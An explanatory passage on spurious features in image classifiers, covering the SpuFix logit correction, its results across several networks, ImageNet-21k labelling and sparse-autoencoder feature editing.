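The repair didn't lower accuracy on the original photos, which is encouraging because removing useful evidence often does. But the second test uses the same kind of noise as the training, so a network could do well on it by learning to ignore noisy regions while still treating clean noodles as evidence for a wok. Testing the network on Spurious ImageNet would show whether this happened.

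*Spurious Features Everywhere* proposes a repair called SpuFix that needs no retraining. It subtracts the positive scores of the spurious components $S_k$ from the logit:

$$\text{logit}_k^{\text{fixed}}(x) = \text{logit}_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max(\alpha_l(x),\, 0)$$

In the invented fireboat example, this lowers the logit from 8.5 to 5. To repair another classifier, SpuFix finds the direction in its last layer that varies most closely with each spurious component across the training photos. The researchers tested this on many networks, including these:

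| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet101 | 82.8% | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| EVA-G/14 CLIP | 89.8% | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

The repair clearly works for the network in which the researchers found the features. For the more accurate networks, it does almost no harm but also achieves little. Perhaps one direction captures only part of how these networks represent a spurious feature.

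SpuFix and Spurious ImageNet rely on the same component scores, which could make the results look too good, so the researchers also collected ten photos each of bird feeders, canal scenes and flags without using any scores. The robust network wrongly classified 21 of the 30 photos as a hummingbird, gondola or flagpole before SpuFix was applied, and seven afterward.

SpuFix's formula removes only positive scores, so it addresses false positives but not missed objects. For example, a fountain's water jet no longer counts as evidence for "fireboat", but if the absence of a jet counts against a fireboat in dry dock, it still does after the repair.

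Another possible repair is to give the spurious feature its own label. ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus. A vision transformer trained only on the usual 1,000 classes had an AUC of 0.850, compared with 0.917 for one first trained on ImageNet-21k. Separate labels help but aren't always enough. The usual 1,000 classes already include "fountain" and "carbonara", and classifiers trained on them still use water jets as evidence for fireboats and apparently noodles as evidence for woks.

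Sparse autoencoders can combine the advantages of these lists with those of the atlas, because they learn one set of features from the photos of all classes. If an autoencoder rewrites the last layer's activations as $b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, feature $i$ adds $f_i\,(w_k \cdot d_i)$ to the logit of class $k$. For example, if a water jet feature has a strength of 4, and $w_k \cdot d_i$ is 0.5 for "fireboat" and 0.6 for "fountain", the feature adds 2 to the fireboat logit and 2.4 to the fountain logit. One could remove only the 2 added to "fireboat", whereas deleting the feature from the layer would also make fountains harder to recognize.

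A person would need to label each feature only once, and could then look for classes that it shouldn't support. A baseball feature with a large positive value for "great white shark" would stand out even if no photo contained both a baseball and a shark. Some of the evidence may remain in the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, though, so after the repair someone would need to paste the baseball into the whale photo again and check the accuracy on ordinary photos of sharks.
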